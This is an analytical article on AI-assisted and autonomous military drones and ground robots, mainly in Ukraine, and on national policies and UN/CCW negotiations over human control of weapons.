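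AI guidance helps less with this than its makers suggest, because someone usually still has to fly the drone to the target. Watling also found that Ukrainian operators were unenthusiastic about the guidance. One experienced officer said that pilots who still had a video feed would never choose lock-on guidance, because it greatly reduced effectiveness against all but a few kinds of target. The prevailing view was that it worked best on objects with a regular outline, such as antennas, air-defence systems and other drones. This is hard to reconcile with a general success rate of 70 to 80 percent, though for a drone that has lost its link, guidance could still be much better than none.

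### What ground robots have taken over

In the assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukraine sent machines where infantry would normally have gone. Ground robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while FPV drones attacked from above. CSIS reports that the machines destroyed the Russian positions and that the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people still made the decisions and steered every machine remotely, away from the area of greatest danger.

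After an attack, someone also has to hold the position. Ukrainian officials say that remotely controlled armed robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025. The robots needed reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times, so people or other machines had to keep supplying them.

Fedorov said that ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, including supply runs and evacuations. That is about 226 a day, or one for every 5 kilometres of front. A ground robot evacuated Meskov, the wounded pilot. But many units had none, and Kostiuk and colleagues still described ground robots as experimental and said they had particular trouble with the last stretch of a journey.

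A deputy battalion commander in the 38th Marine Brigade said that robots failed to reach the positions four times out of five. If every attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. A single mission can take a whole day. When an attempt fails, a robot is lost instead of a stretcher team, which is much safer for the team, but the wounded soldier has to keep waiting either way.

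AI might help when operators lose contact with a robot or take a wrong turn. On 2 December 2026, Militarnyi reported that Ukraine's Achilles brigade had tested TerMIT ground robots with an AI navigation module in combat in late August. The route took 17 hours. The manufacturer, Tencore, called the test the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles, but nobody else has confirmed this.

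The module searches for a path or the tracks of other vehicles and assesses whether the robot can get through. It only has to determine whether an obstacle blocks the way, not whether it is a fallen tree or a wrecked car. But Tencore was still working on letting the robot continue without an operator, communications or satellite navigation, and said most of the requested missions lacked these. The test therefore supports the claim that software can do some of the driving, but it doesn't yet show that a robot can bring a casualty out alone when jamming cuts the link.

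Two Ukrainian commanders told Watling that losses were about 5 percent in successful attacks over favourable ground and 10 percent over unfavourable ground. The units in these attacks prepared carefully and combined drones and robots with artillery, jamming and armoured vehicles. Unsuccessful assaults without these methods lost up to 50 percent. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of the methods because it compares successful attacks with failed ones, and it doesn't separate the effect of robots from that of the other methods.

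### Friendly fire

Soldiers can also die when their own side's systems mistake them for the enemy. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working.

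A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained such crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board criticised the software's broad criteria for recognising missiles and the lack of training in spotting false alarms. Ten days after that crew fired, another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

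The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This is an example of automation bias, which later experiments measured. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also pointed out that few of the objects in the sky were hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

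Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after a night of defending against Houthi drones and missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived.

The two sides in Ukraine are unusually hard to tell apart on the ground. ISW describes a front without a continuous line, where Russian and Ukrainian positions are mixed together in the kill zone. Limiting where a drone may attack therefore can't keep it away from friendly troops as it could if the two sides held separate areas. Equipment doesn't reliably show which side a unit is on either. Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian platoon commander who spoke to Reuters, has a T-72 tank that Ukraine captured from Russia, so correctly identifying it as a T-72 isn't enough to determine whose it is.

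Poorly coordinated jamming adds to the danger because it can cut off a unit's own drones and radios. Watling found that friendly losses are inevitable when forces do not coordinate jamming, and that even a single platoon may need to plan which signals its vehicles will block. Neither army publishes a count of soldiers hit by its own drones, so there is no way to tell whether AI has made such incidents more or less common.

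### Surrendering to a drone

Additional Protocol I protects enemy soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. The protection lasts only as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape.

Soldiers have surrendered to drones. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone to spare him. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian positions while Russian forces fired at him. Ukraine has also run a programme that explains to Russian soldiers how to surrender this way. In July 2025, its 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners using ground robots and FPV drones, without any infantry present. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who said he did not see a single Ukrainian soldier until he surrendered.

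These cases depended on people who understood a gesture and could change their plans. A drone cannot search or guard a prisoner, so its crew has to lead the prisoner to someone who can. A one-way attack drone with a few minutes of battery left is badly suited to leading anyone, and its pilot may need to call in another drone.

Recognition software would first have to detect the gesture. The figures in the table are for a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, with a camera that has a 40-degree field of view and produces a picture 1,280 pixels wide.

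| Distance to the soldier | Time to impact | Height of a standing adult | Width of an arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 36 s | 3 pixels | Less than 1 pixel |
| 300 m | 11 s | 10 pixels | Less than 1 pixel |
| 150 m | 5 s | 21 pixels | About 1 pixel |
| 50 m | 2 s | 62 pixels | 3 to 4 pixels |

A soldier's raised arms become reasonably clear only in the last two seconds or so before impact. By then it would probably be too late to stop the attack, even for a pilot controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The cable adds almost no delay, but the pilot needs time to notice the gesture and react, and the drone needs time to turn. Software aboard the drone reacts faster, but a simple tracker follows a soldier the same way whether the soldier is aiming a rifle or holding up both hands.

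Even with a sharper camera, a harder problem would remain, because surrender depends on what a person intends. Someone with raised hands may be surrendering, signalling to a comrade or shielding their face. Someone who has thrown away a rifle and is crawling towards the enemy may also be surrendering, even without raising their hands. A human observer would look at what happened before and after, and could wait before deciding.

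Wounds are even harder to recognise. In the kill zone, healthy soldiers lie still when they hear a drone, and a body under a blanket looks much the same to a thermal camera whether the person is hiding, unconscious or recently dead. Visible injuries are also an unreliable sign of whether a soldier can still fight, since a soldier with a leg wound may still be firing and one who looks unhurt may be dying of internal bleeding. Ground robots carry ammunition forward and casualties back, so identifying the robot correctly does not show whether a wounded person is on it.

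Developers could train software to break off an attack whenever it detects a possible surrender. Suppose a drone unit encounters 1,000 soldiers, of whom 5 are trying to surrender. A detector that recognises 80 percent of surrenders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other soldiers as surrendering would spare 4 of the 5, along with about 50 soldiers who were still fighting. Commanders would be tempted to make the detector less sensitive or switch it off, especially once enemy soldiers learned that raising their hands made drones turn away. The law forbids pretending to surrender in order to kill or capture an enemy, but frightened soldiers could still raise their hands to save themselves.

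A person watching the video can also get all of this wrong, or see a surrender and attack anyway. But that person can hesitate, ask someone else or send a second drone for a closer look. In the alleged test near Chasiv Yar, the drones sent back no live video, so nobody would have known if one of the Russian soldiers had raised his hands.

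## National and international rules on human control

International humanitarian law protects a soldier who surrenders, but no treaty requires a person to be watching when he does. Additional Protocol I places its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and does not specify how closely they must supervise a weapon afterwards. Governments have filled this gap mostly with national policies, which they can change on their own, and have argued for more than ten years about whether to adopt a treaty.

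### The American standard

The United States has the most detailed public policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on remotely operated armed platforms, so it applies to many drones whose operators pick every target. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

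The directive sets no minimum time for looking at a target, no limit on how many drones one person may oversee, and no requirement to keep a working link after a drone locks onto its target. An officer who supervised 24 final approaches in 18 seconds may well have failed to exercise appropriate judgment, but a lawyer would have to base that case on the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks. Just Security thinks the directive needs tighter definitions more than an overhaul, partly because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones.

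The revision that President Trump ordered was due by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. Some of the new rules may stay secret, since the White House memorandum provides for a classified annex.

The memorandum could influence the new text in either direction. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Under a strict reading of that definition, a drone that flies its last kilometre without a link is not controllable for those 36 seconds. Under a looser reading, the drone would be controllable if engineers could correct its software before the next flight.

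Two groups in Congress want firmer limits. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases or airspace after an incident, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and wrote the human judgment standard into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill with that standard, the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its directive.

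The draft would also require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped.

It is hard to tell how well American practice matches the policy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review. The time officers spent on each target in the 2026 war against Iran is also not public.

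The new Autonomous Warfare Command will soon have to turn the standard into training and orders. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgment. This is weak evidence of what the command's rules will be, but it shows that its leaders will have to deliver the systems first.

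### What other governments promise

The British government told parliament in 2013 that its weapons would always be under human control. Its 2022 policy on military AI instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence counts both real-time supervision and limits set in advance as forms of involvement, so an officer who draws a boundary on a map an hour before the attack might satisfy the policy. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined.

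British forces have sometimes been stricter than this wording requires. The Brimstone missile could originally search an area for vehicles by radar, but aircrews in Afghanistan needed to single out a particular target, so the missile was given laser guidance.

Israel has told other governments that human judgement will always be part of the process and that existing law is enough. That process runs from design to use, so the judgement could come long before the attack. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, can hit a radar that no person picked. By contrast, a person approved each strike in the disputed accounts of 20-second reviews in Gaza, and the argument is over what that approval involved.

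China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its 2022 working paper classes such weapons as "unacceptable" only if they are lethal, work without any human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves new behaviour beyond what people expected. Few real weapons would meet all five conditions. The Molniya that crashed in Zaporizhzhia had no link through which anyone could stop it, but no public evidence suggests that it learned new behaviour in flight, so the ban China supports would probably not cover it. China has not fought a war recently, so its practice cannot be checked against its stated position.

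Russia accepts that people should control weapons but insists that each state may choose how, including by indirect means. This makes it hard to show that Russia has broken its own policy. If the V2U drone selects its own targets, as Ukrainian specialists believe, Russia can reply that the people who programmed it exercised control. Even the most direct control did not protect civilians around Kherson, where Russian drone pilots used it to hunt them.

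Ukraine's policy is the hardest to establish. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from a government-backed outlet, reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. That passage gives no title, number or date for the rules. The article later reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons.

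Both statements could be true if the ministry has operating rules for particular systems, such as interceptors, but no general policy. That would also explain the puzzling claim in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. A duty to verify the target is much narrower than a ban on guidance software, and a unit could fulfill that duty while using terminal guidance every day.

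The international texts that Ukraine has accepted contain no such prohibition. Additional Protocol I has no rule against autonomous weapons. Ukraine has also endorsed the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, states should take appropriate care, train personnel and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended, but a person need not approve each target. Human approval in Ukraine is therefore better described as a practice, perhaps backed by internal orders, than as a published law.

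Some Ukrainian practice is already hard to reconcile with rules on human control. Fedorov described tests in occupied Crimea of drones that select targets independently. According to the defence ministry, one interceptor's software identifies the enemy drone after the operator has ordered the attack. If the rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages, that interceptor does not comply unless the operator's earlier selection counts as verification.

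### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, proposed new law in 2021 to cover weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Software in such a weapon compares what the sensors pick up with a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, so the user doesn't choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen.

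The ICRC would ban outright any of these weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and any whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second group could include weapons whose software keeps learning during use.

It would allow the rest under strict limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and over a limited area. A person would have to be able to supervise them, step in and switch them off in time.

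In the earlier example, a self-targeting drone would be allowed to attack armoured vehicles on parts of the supply road that civilians had left. It would not be allowed to attack pickups, even if soldiers were driving many of them, because a pickup is a military target only when it is used for military purposes. The limit on where the drone can operate would also rule out the town road, where the imaginary recogniser flagged five civilian vehicles for every military one.

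The ban on attacking people does not cover attacks on tanks, even though these usually kill the crew too. The ICRC's distinction has a practical basis, because a working enemy tank is a lawful target whatever its crew intends. A soldier on foot, however, may be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone's camera may not show this until two seconds before impact. There is also a moral argument that software should not decide to kill a person because an image matches a profile.

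The ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 18 November during the treaty talks in Geneva, warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. In 2023, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had jointly called for a treaty by the end of 2026.

### Which rules reach a supervised drone

International humanitarian law applies to every use in the table below. The US directive and the ICRC's proposal reach only some of them.

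| Use of the drone | US directive | ICRC proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pilot steers an FPV munition by hand until impact | Probably exempt as manually guided | Does not apply |
| An operator selects a truck and software steers after lock | Semi-autonomous, normally no senior review | Does not apply |
| Software selects armoured vehicles in a set area and an operator can veto | Autonomous, senior review unless exempt or waived | Restricts |
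| An interceptor selects attack drones by itself | Autonomous, possible exemption when defending a staffed base | Restricts |
| Software selects individual soldiers | Autonomous, senior review unless waived | Bans |
| Software lists targets and an officer approves each | List software is outside the weapon definition | Does not apply |

Most drones that armies use at scale belong in the first two rows. The pilots around Kherson broke existing law, but they would not have broken any rule in the ICRC's proposed treaty. The treaty also would not cover a reviewer who approves a list of names at 20 seconds each, because a person has intervened.

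Negotiators could cover these cases by requiring meaningful human control over all attacks, defined by the elements that the group Article 36 proposed in 2013. An approval given without enough information would then not count as meaningful control. They could also decide that approving an attack without time to check it does not count as human intervention, which would move some nominally supervised weapons into the restricted rows. Either rule would need a way to measure whether a check was real, and armies would dispute any number used to set the standard.

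### UN resolutions and the road to Geneva

The UN General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but its votes show where governments stand. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a text intended to move states towards negotiations by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in voting against the 2025 text.

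The detailed work takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair turned these into a draft that changed from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

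The experts agreed on a final set of elements in September 2026. The next month, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions and would have built on the elements.

### The Seventh Review Conference

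The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Halfway through, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on its side. According to the headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, all of them support a treaty, but the legal news service Jurist describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. Jurist's description is safer, because a government that is willing to negotiate may still reject the result. The figure of 98 is not independent of the September count of 70 states, which came from Automated Decision Research, the coalition's own research arm.

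Even so, if all 98 belong to the convention, they would make up about three-quarters of its parties. Under the consensus rule, that majority could not open negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the closed sessions, though Løvold plainly favours a treaty and bases parts of the account on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

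The supporters then made a series of concessions. The "protocol" became an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding parts, though the text kept a presumption that it would eventually be a protocol. That presumption was later removed. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

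The United States wanted voluntary norms, according to Jurist, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. Once it is drafted, the parties will decide whether it should be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". He has a point, since the new mandate is to produce an instrument, not just elements of one as before. But the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The critics' concern seems better founded, because any party can still block the text or, after two years of work on it, keep it from becoming legally binding. Russia also objected even to mentioning prohibitions, which suggests that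 the hardest bargaining has not started.

Supporters of a treaty on human control could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They could also take it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after three states had blocked consensus. Such a treaty could have much stronger rules, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the mine ban.

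### What Trump and Xi are said to have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). "SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI. Voice of America also reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

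Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase is broader than Bessent's and doesn't mention military decisions.

In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. Each side can quote a written statement when the other departs from it. Bessent's version would be hard to apply even if both governments published it, because "involved" could mean approving each target or only ordering the mission, such as by launching a drone to attack whatever it finds in a marked area.

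### Existing law or new law

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing law already covers drones. The principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to any weapon, including future ones. Russia's attacks in Kherson support this argument, because existing rules already forbade them but no commander or court was willing to enforce those rules.

A ban could also outlaw software that protects people, such as a program that recognises an ambulance and blocks the attack. Voluntary norms are easier to update, as the Americans intend to do through a yearly review. A treaty definition agreed in 2028 might be obsolete before enough states ratified it. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, because a supervised drone and an unsupervised one can carry the same computer and differ only in their code.

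Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing duties assume somebody judges each attack but don't specify when that person must do so or how much they must know. The British doctrine note of 2011 and Small Wars Journal, for example, disagree about whether the law requires a human to judge at all. A more definite rule would help a soldier who needs an answer before launch or a prosecutor who needs one afterwards.

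The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a good precedent for adding a specific rule to a general one. The law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but the ban removed the need to argue each case, and states adopted it before any army had made the lasers a normal weapon. The difficulty of verifying a treaty is a weaker objection than it first appears, because existing law has the same problem. To prove that a strike was disproportionate, an investigator has to find out what the commander expected, which the wreckage can't show. A treaty could at least require mission files and logs, which would help investigators assess both proportionality and compliance with the treaty.

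The case for new law is strong where software selects people as targets, because general rules are too loose there and the camera may not show who is surrendering. The case is much weaker for preventing the kind of harm that monitors have counted so far, because they could link almost none of it to autonomous selection.

### Restraint by a state under attack

Ukraine could object for a different reason. It has fewer soldiers than Russia, jamming cuts its pilots' links to their drones, and Russia appears to be fielding drones that select their own targets. If such drones would stop an assault, a government that refuses to use them accepts the deaths of its own soldiers, and perhaps the occupation of more towns, to observe a limit that the invader ignores. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential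 threat "will use whatever means possible".

This argument can't justify violating the duties to spare civilians and to accept surrender. Those duties do not depend on the enemy's conduct, so Ukraine remains bound by them however often Russia breaks them. But joining a new treaty is voluntary, so a state may reasonably ask what it would lose by doing so.

Air defence would lose little under the treaty proposed by the ICRC. An interceptor that picks out Shahed drones attacks objects that are military by nature, so the treaty would restrict its use but not ban it. Self-targeting drones could still find and attack tanks and artillery in places that civilians have left.

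The ban on attacking people would restrict armies much more. Russia now sends few tanks near the front and many soldiers on foot, so the treaty would rule out autonomous attacks on the most common targets there, in an area with few civilians. Supporters have to justify this restriction by pointing to the soldiers who surrender or lie wounded in the same area, and to the likelihood that a drone built for a front with few civilians will later fly over a town. Events in Zaporizhzhia, where Russia reportedly aimed test drones at a city, support the second reason.

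Countries under threat may abandon a ban that binds only their own side. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, began leaving the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.
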